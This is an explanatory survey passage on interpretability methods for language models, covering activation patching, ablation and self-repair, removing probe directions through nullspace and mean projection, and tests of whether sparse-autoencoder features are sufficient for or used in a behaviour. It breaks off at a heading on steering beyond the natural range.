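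Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with replacing a word by a similar one. After each kind of corruption, Zhang and Nanda restored activations from the clean prompt to see which parts of the model brought the answer back. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring activations in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

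Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. On the indirect-object task, one head in the first layer normally helps by detecting the repeated name. With noise, the head appeared to harm performance in the same test, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results based on noise are wrong, but they recommend word replacement.

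### Activations that no input produces

Even a value from a real input can produce an unnatural activation, because it replaces only part of the current activation. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for swaps of single coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 10 around the origin. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (10, 10), which is 14.1 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough swaps, this will happen for almost any shape. The exception is a box aligned with the axes, because it contains every combination of its coordinate values.

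For sparse features, the equivalent is installing a "plural" feature from another sentence while the "singular" feature stays active. Each feature is active at a normal strength, but the model may never have processed the two together.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, move activations away from their natural distribution. They do not take this to invalidate the results. A change is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a route to the output that natural inputs never use. An ablated model could then keep a behaviour through that route.

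Researchers often check for this by measuring how far the edited activation is from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 changed the length of activations by no more than about 10% and left each with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. Natural activations differed from one another by similar amounts. The edits also moved activations about equally far at all the positions tested, but affected the output mainly at one of them. This second result is better evidence against general disruption, which should not depend so strongly on position.

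Small distances are not enough by themselves. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then edited the activation at one position to try to change the model's choice of verb or pronoun. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed later layers into unusual states. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which edits depended on them.

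Liu and Chen took the edits that produced the intended answer and tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those that had worked through an artificial pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. The edits that worked through an artificial pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

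Liu and Chen propose a test of the later layers instead. They record each neuron's range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then repeat the edit with the later MLP neurons confined to those ranges and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The score was 0.82 or more when the artificial pathway pushed single neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

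In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on the agreement task when Liu and Chen searched for an effective direction but excluded those known to represent the subject's number. They call these edits candidates rather than confirmed cases. The low rate in GPT-2 and Pythia does not rule out unusual combinations of normal values.

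These experiments install an answer rather than remove one, so they apply most directly to sufficiency tests that install a feature.

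## Compensation after ablation

An ablation can mislead even with a well-chosen replacement value, because later parts of the model may change their outputs in ways that offset the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make a part that contributes a lot to a behaviour look unnecessary.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair when they ablated all three name movers in their indirect-object circuit. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They picked the eight backup heads with the most influence on the output and called them backup name movers. In the unedited model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

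Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so the network has to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

The researchers gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time, replacing it with values from 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every later part held at its unedited value. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later parts can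 change in response.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of inputs they use. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

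For some layers, the change in later layers was nearly proportional to the lost direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in that change, almost all of which came from the MLPs.

### Backup and erasure

The attention layer whose effect grows and the MLPs whose effect weakens are different mechanisms, but an ablation can give the same result for both. Suppose part A adds 10 to the right answer's logit. If a later part B contributes 7 more when A is ablated, the logit falls by only 3.

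| Mechanism | B before | B after ablating A | A and B together before | Together after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Erasure | −7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the backup case, A supplied all 10 points, so the drop of 3 understates its role. In the erasure case, B was already cancelling 7 of A's 10 points, so the drop of 3 is A's true net contribution and the direct effect of 10 overstates it. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases only by also measuring B in the unedited model.

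In the erasure case, a circuit that includes A but not B would score 10 instead of 3. This is one way faithfulness can exceed 1.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found both kinds of compensation in GPT-2 Small. They studied L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had found working against the right name. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this copy suppression. On ordinary web text, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

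In the indirect-object task, the name movers raise the correct name's logit, and the suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. When the name movers are ablated, the suppressing heads lower it less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in the later heads.

Backup heads compensate in another way. They copy names, but in the unedited model they attend less to a name because the name movers are already predicting it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and so copy more of it to the output.

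### Single heads on ordinary text

These studies used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla study ablated whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text in models from several families, using 1 million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

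Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a given token hardly predicted what ablation would do.

Part of the compensation came from the normalisation step before the output, which also amplified what remained in heavily pruned circuits. Removing a head's output usually has a similar effect, because it reduces the number by which this step divides the residual stream. If the right token's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation makes the divisor smaller by a factor of 1.02, the new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later head or neuron has responded.

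Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values out of the average.

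Another part of the compensation came from neurons in the last MLP layer that normally counteract the ablated head and do so less once it is removed, as in the erasure row of the table. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of 11,008 neurons made up at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons responded depended on the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

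Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They speculated that some of it occurs because each layer may correct the errors remaining in a draft of the final answer, so a later head can do a task that an earlier head left undone. They supported this idea by finding that backup name movers begin to copy names when they receive the input that the name movers normally receive. As evidence against it, they had seen no sign that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, have substitutes.

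They consider incomplete self-repair a manageable problem for circuit research. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance will seldom hide them, though parts near the threshold can be misclassified. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor at its unedited value.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later parts of the model already depend on the ablated part before the edit, and ablation exposes this dependence. Comparing the model with and without the earlier part can't test the idea, because a later part that switches on only after the loss can produce the same two measurements as one that always responds in proportion to the earlier part. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the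 strength of the earlier part in steps.

Four models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were asked whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The metric was the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each model, replacing the values of one or two MLP neurons, the core neurons, with their values from the partner statement reduced the metric by 53–57%.

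Let a core neuron's value be a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner. With m as the average of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), the experimenters set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement value v:

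λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the normal, or clean, value is 4 and the partner's value, the counterfactual, is 1. Then m = 2.5 and Δ = −3. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 2.5 / (−3) = −1.67. Replacing the neuron with a dataset mean of 2 gives λ = 2 × 0.5 / (−3) = −0.33. Zeroing therefore pushes the model further towards the opposite verdict than the opposite statement would.

The second half of the experiment measures how a later neuron or direction responds. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its strength with its strength on the partner statement and recorded how much the metric fell. They call this its contribution, E. A positive E means it supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means it works against it. They propose that E follows a straight line:

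E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the connection. As the core's signal weakens, a direction with a negative γ (a counterweight) becomes more helpful, and one with a positive γ (a relay) becomes less helpful. The table continues the example with a counterweight that has own = −0.5 and γ = −2.

| Core value | Dose λ | Contribution E |
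|---|---|---|
| 4 (clean) | 1 | −2.5 |
| 2.5 (midpoint) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 (dataset mean) | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 (counterfactual) | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −1.67 | 2.83, if the line continued |

The intermediate rows show that the helper responds steadily as the core is changed, beginning with the smallest change. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that zeroing the core had activated the helper.

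The experiments moved the core by equal and opposite amounts on the two statements, whereas an ordinary ablation uses one constant for both. A constant of zero is a dose of −1.67 for the statement above but +1.67 for its partner, whose clean value is 1, so it exaggerates the partner's normal signal. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a constant can remove the difference between true and false statements but cannot reverse it, so the table describes their swaps better than it describes a standard ablation.

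The dose view could explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Mean ablation has an average dose of about 0 on a balanced dataset, but the formula divides by Δ, so pairs with similar values receive large doses, up to 5.1 in size. A value resampled from a balanced set of statements is about equally likely to leave the core almost unchanged or to reverse it. It is uncertain whether this explains the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because ordinary text has no partner statements from which to calculate a dose.

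### How well the line fits

Before running any doses, Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose the later directions, selecting those that strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One Gemma neuron contributed −2.1 in the unedited model and about +1.1 when the core had its partner's values.

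The count of 68 directions that respond to the core is based only on slopes, so it does not show that each response is linear. To test this, the researchers fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then compared the lines' predictions with the measured responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The held-out R², the share of variation that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses better, and so did joining neighbouring measurements. The response is smooth and a line approximates it fairly well, but the data do not establish that it is linear.

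The held-out measurements are also averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a neuron switched abruptly on every pair, but at a different dose each time, the average could still change gradually. Individual pairs would have to show the same gradual response to rule this out.

Some counterweights do not oppose the verdict in the unedited model. One direction in Mistral has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so its clean contribution is positive, at about 0.22. It still counts as a counterweight because it would contribute more if the core were weaker. Counterweights therefore have a negative connection to the core before the ablation, and this connection often, but not always, makes them oppose the verdict.

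The weights are independent evidence for such a connection. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later part reads from it. Directions more closely aligned with the core's tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as well with a direction's clean contribution as with its slope.

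### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They varied two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven passed the test for the law, which this time included a check for curvature, and all seven were counterweights. Five of them were backup name movers. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest.

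Two other backup heads did not respond measurably. The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response, apparently because it depends on the name movers largely through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight, and R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

These results fit McDougall and colleagues' account better than they fit the idea of a "backup". If the name movers normally reduce the backup heads' attention to a name, weakening the name movers a little should restore a little of that attention. Five of the heads do seem to respond this way. This changes the interpretation of the original 5% drop, because the backup heads were already connected to the name movers before the ablation.

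The disagreement with Rushing and Nanda over normalisation is smaller than it looks because the two studies used different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues audited one counterweight in each of three models and found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of its response. In half of the measurements, normalisation would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. But they swapped the core's value for another, which need not shorten the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which usually does shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletions, so Rushing and Nanda's estimate that normalisation explains around 30% of the compensation for ablated heads still stands.

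### From neurons to features

Outside the indirect-object test, the evidence for the dose law comes from one true-or-false task with the answer read at a single token. The law holds only for doses between 1 and −1, the range between a statement's normal value and its partner's. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and the straight line overestimates them. Zero ablation in the worked example falls in this region. Ahmad and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some parts are backups in the original sense, with almost no connection to the core in the unedited model, and become active only after an ablation.

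They studied neurons and directions taken from the weights, not SAE features. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features among their open questions. If features behave the same way, subtracting one would change the feature strengths and error terms in later layers, and some of those changes would counteract the ablation. A small effect on the output could then mean that the model does not use the feature, that something else took over its role, or that something was already cancelling it. Measuring the later features with and without the ablation would help distinguish these cases. Holding the later features and error terms at their unedited values would give the feature's direct effect.

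## Information that survives the removal of one direction

Even without self-repair, a behaviour can survive an ablation that removes too little. If a model represents the same information in several directions, removing one of them leaves the information in the activation, where later layers can still use it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) offers a simple check for this problem and measures the effect of removing many directions instead of one.

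### What removing a probe's direction leaves behind

To read a property from an activation h, a linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The list of weights, w, is a direction in the same space as the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the property, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers often remove the probe's direction and measure how well the model still performs its task. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

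h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The product h · ŵ is the activation's component along the probe's direction. The edit sets that component to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers usually take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a small loss as evidence that it does not.

Both conclusions assume that the edit removed the property. Jiang gives a counterexample with two numbers. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, so that its activation is h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. The edit changes the activation to h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but y is still in the activation, and a new probe can read it from the second number. The model also fails if its later layers use the first copy, but it works as before if they use the second.

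In practice, a probe would seldom use only one of two identical copies. Training usually penalises large weights, which leads the probe to weight both copies equally, so removing the direction (1, 1) deletes both. Copies of different sizes are harder to remove. Jiang rescales every coordinate to the same variance before training the probe, then divides the weights by the original scales. For h = (y, 2y), this gives the direction (2, 1), and removing it leaves (−0.6y, 1.2y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly.

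Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, also found redundant information in Google's language model BERT. They estimated how much each half of an activation reveals about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information) and the second 2.6, but the whole activation contained only 2.7, when it would have contained about 4.8 if the halves had held separate information. They then trained probes while randomly switching off some of the inputs, which encourages a probe to use every copy of the information. Edits based on these probes sometimes changed BERT's predictions where edits based on ordinary probes had little or no effect.

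### Refitting the probe

Jiang checks the edit by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the edit did not remove the property.

The main experiments used small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens) and two older recurrent designs. The three tasks were determining whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and counting how many brackets are currently open. In each task, the probe predicted the quantity that the network had to output.

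Refitting the probes after the edit restored almost all of their accuracy. In the first layer of the bracket-counting transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both before the edit and after refitting. In the last layer of the parity Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 60 trained networks, 58 of the refitted probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions that a probe with several possible answers had used.

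Removing one direction made the bracket-counting networks lose close to a third of their accuracy, while the networks for the other two tasks lost at most 4.9%. These figures are uncertain because an appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks. The refitting result does not depend on the size of these losses.

Jiang concludes that the size of the loss cannot show whether the model needed the property. A large loss can still show that the model depends on the removed direction, since removing random directions with similar variance did almost no damage. Similarly, an SAE feature can be necessary because later layers read its direction, even if the same information is also present elsewhere in the activation. A small loss is harder to interpret, because the model may be using another copy of the information.

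### Erasing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, removes directions until a linear probe can no longer read the property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation. What remains lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of activations with no component along that direction.
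3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

The directions removed over successive rounds span a subspace, which an experimenter can delete while the model runs. This method does not guarantee the removal of nonlinear information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on a set of word vectors to remove gender information. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy.

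In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this method into a test of necessity by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measuring how well it still predicted words. Erasing coarse part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%. Erasing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could recover that information with 85% accuracy, so BERT evidently did not need it in a linear form by that stage.

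Jiang applied the same test to two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the artificial tasks. The table gives each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. For example, if guessing would give 50%, a fall from 99% to 64% is a loss of 35/49 = 0.71.

| Model and task | Loss, one direction | Loss, up to 256 probe directions | Loss, as many random directions | Probe accuracy left |
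|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 54% (chance 50%) |
| Mamba, parity | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 64% (chance 50%) |
| Pythia, brackets | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 42% (chance 9%) |
| Mamba, brackets | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 49% (chance 9%) |

Jiang removed the single direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and the larger set of directions at the first layer where the probe came close to that accuracy. For parity, the two layers were the same or nearly the same.

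The parity rows are a good check on the method because the correct result is almost certain in advance. The probe reads the answer the model must give from the last few layers, where little computation remains, so the model could hardly succeed without that information. A loss near zero after removing one direction is therefore a false negative. The large loss after erasing the subspace is unsurprising for the same reason, and it is weaker evidence about properties that a model uses only as intermediate steps.

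Mamba's zero for parity has another explanation. Rescaling produced a probe direction along which the activations varied no more than along a random direction, so removing it changed very little. Jiang does not treat this zero as evidence about the model.

The larger losses are also imprecise. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and Pythia's loss of 0.71 on parity has a standard deviation of 0.35 over four runs. In one small Mamba network, erasing 23 directions reduced the parity probe to 51% but did not reduce the network's performance. This result is puzzling because only a normalisation step and the output layer follow the layer that Jiang edited. Normalisation may have made a nonlinear trace of the answer readable again, but Jiang does not test this.

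Jiang tested sufficiency in Mamba by taking the whole activation at one position in the second-to-last layer and copying it into a run on a different parity string. This restored 97.5% of the logit gap between the two runs. The activation was therefore nearly sufficient for the answer, even though removing any one probe direction in that layer had almost no effect.

### Damage from removing too much

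Removing more directions is more likely to remove the property, but it also removes other information the model needs. The 256 directions in Jiang's pretrained models are a third of each layer's 768 dimensions. On the bracket task, removing that many directions at random eliminated 0.42 of Pythia's accuracy above chance. Much of the 0.92 loss may therefore be general damage.

This damage grows with the number of directions removed, as in the small bracket-counting transformer, whose activations have 128 dimensions. Removing 32 probe directions caused a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones. At 100 directions, the drops were 0.93 and 0.59. Removing 100 probe directions did slightly more harm than removing 32, but gave much weaker evidence that the harm came from losing the bracket count.

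Elazar and colleagues had this problem with BERT, whose activations also have 768 dimensions. They had to remove 738 directions to erase each word's grammatical role, and removing 738 random directions lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test and compared nullspace projection with mean projection. For each value of the property being erased, mean projection removes one direction, which is the difference between the average activation for that value and the average for all the others.

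| Property erased | Method | Directions | Word accuracy after erasure | After as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | Nullspace | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | Mean | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | Nullspace | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | Nullspace | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

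For the first two properties, nullspace projection did less harm than the random control, so its results provide no evidence that BERT uses them. The control was extreme, since removing 779 random directions eliminates all 768 dimensions and removing 765 leaves only three. Mean projection needed far fewer directions, and its effect was clearly larger than the control's for all three properties.

The earlier example h = (y, 2y) shows why averages can be better than a probe's weights for choosing which direction to remove. The difference between the average activations for two values of y lies along (1, 2), and removing that direction deletes y in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed the word vectors less. *LEACE* (2023) introduced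 another precise method and found that erasing part of speech greatly worsened the predictions of several language models, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect.

Another way to detect excess damage is to give the model the erased labels back and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored grammatical roles, accuracy reached 87.1% after nullspace projection and 96.8% after mean projection. This check is imperfect because retraining can also repair unrelated damage.

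*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off with separate probes, which scored from 0 to 1 how completely an edit removed one property and how little it changed another. For the subject's grammatical number in BERT's last layer, nullspace projection at its best setting scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for sparing the other property. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch the subject to the opposite grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72. Part of this gap may come from the scoring probes. Every subject in a real sentence is singular or plural, so the probes were not trained on activations like those that erasure produces.

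### Removing parts one at a time or together

Redundancy also occurs between whole components. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Ye identified components, mostly attention heads in the early layers, that ranked high by gradient but low by the effect of ablating them alone. Across ten networks, ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating each network's whole group together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

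Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the single results predict, but calculates that figure by dividing the joint loss by the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. The ten networks had 35 such heads in total, or three or four per network, so the single losses in a network would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is roughly four times that sum. Ye also selected the components partly for their small individual effects, so the ratio is probably higher than it would be for an arbitrary group.

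Ye attributes the result to components that compensate for one another. Counting only fully correct lists could produce the same pattern without compensation, if the model's margin stays positive when one head is removed but not when several are. Measuring the logits as well would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the single ablations greatly underestimate how much the networks depend on the group.

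### From probe directions to sparse features

Ablating one SAE feature can leave a concept in place for the same reasons, especially when the dictionary splits the concept across several features. Subtracting a feature can remove less than projecting out its direction. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a feature's direction, with 2 from the feature and 1 from overlapping features and the error term. Projection removes all 3, but subtraction removes only the feature's 2.

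Jiang's figures do not carry over to SAEs. The erasure tests used artificial tasks, linear probes and models of at most 160 million parameters. A probe's direction is trained to separate the values of one property, while an SAE's directions are trained to reconstruct the whole activation with few active features, so one SAE feature might capture more or less of a concept than one probe direction. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) does test SAE features, and reports that suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted features stay close to the values that suppressed it.

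After ablating a group of features, a researcher can easily adapt the refitting check by training a probe for the concept on the edited activation, including the error term. If the probe succeeds, behaviour that survives the ablation is not evidence that the model does not need the concept. However, the probe's success would not show that the model uses the remaining information.

Even when a probe fails at the edited layer, the property may reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers may have recovered part of speech from nonlinear traces or recomputed it from the identity of the word. Training probes on later layers as well would show whether a property has reappeared.

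## Known and unknown entities: steering, installing and removing a feature

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and checks whether the behaviour appears. This avoids the problem of redundant copies, but the multiple is often so large that the feature becomes far stronger than it ever is on ordinary text. Two features in Gemma 2 2B show how much steering results can differ from those of milder edits.

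### Two features that track whether the model knows an entity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other. A feature's separation score is the difference between how often it is active on each group, so a feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types.

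The best known-entity feature activates on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-entity feature activates on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested these features in the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about things it doesn't recognise. They added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, but the effects were smaller.

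Ferrando and colleagues also tested removal by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model then declined much less often. This is evidence that the direction as a whole, across the model, is necessary for declining, but it doesn't show that one feature at one token is necessary. The edit also removes any contribution other features make along that direction. The study compared the steering results with those from ten random features, but that comparison was not a control for this edit.

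### Installation, removal and rescue

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) argue that steering shows only that an edit can control a behaviour. To test whether a feature is sufficient for the behaviour, or whether the model uses it, they set the feature only to values within the range it takes on natural inputs.

Each test pairs a target input c₁, on which the behaviour is common, with a comparison input c₀, on which it is less common. For the entity features, c₁ asks about an unknown entity and c₀ about a known entity of the same type. The behaviour is abstention, in which the model gives no substantive answer and instead expresses uncertainty, claims it is unable to answer, declines, or rejects the question's premise.

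Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the feature has the value z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation puts the target's value into the comparison input, and removal puts the comparison's value into the target input:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

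removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Installing the feature measures how far it is sufficient for the behaviour. Removing it is a resample ablation and measures how far the behaviour depends on it.

Downstream rescue begins with an edit to an earlier layer of the target input that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The experimenter then restores the feature to Z₁ while leaving the earlier edit in place. If Y(U) is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y(U+R) is the behaviour after the restoration, the score is the share of the damage that the restoration reverses:

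rescue = E[Y(U+R) − Y(U)] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U)]

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that removal can miss a feature under the OR rule and restoration can miss one under the AND rule. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores.

### The agreement features again

The clearest positive result comes from subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Che and Li took 147 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled and edited them all at once, at the last token before the verb in all six layers. The published test sentences mostly repeated material from the training sentences, so Che and Li wrote new ones with 58 groups of new nouns, which gave 232 pairs. The metric is again the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's.

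| Run | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Plural subject, unedited | −3.21 |
| Plural subject, singular values installed | 3.71 |
| Singular subject, unedited | 4.10 |
| Singular subject, plural values put in | −2.85 |
| Singular subject, earlier edit only | 2.89 |
| Singular subject, earlier edit, features restored | 3.95 |

The natural contrast is 7.32. Installing the feature covers 6.93 of it, a score of 0.946, and removing the feature covers 6.96, a score of 0.951. The earlier edit lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and restoration recovers 1.06 of that, so rescue scores 0.877. The rescue score applies only to the part of the contrast that the earlier edit removed, about one-sixth.

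In a similar test, random sets of features, matched for number and for how often they are active, changed the logit difference by at most 0.65. The edit to the agreement features was only about twice as large as the edits to the random sets, so its size doesn't explain its effect.

These scores are much higher than the faithfulness of 0.21 for the 86-node circuit of Marks and colleagues, but the new test is easier. Its prefixes are two tokens long, such as "The nurse", so the edited token is the subject itself and the model doesn't have to carry its number across a clause. Some of the edited features are in the last layer, so installing them can succeed without showing how the model computed them, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. The edit also leaves the error terms in place, so the features might not be enough without them.

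### Steering beyond the natural range

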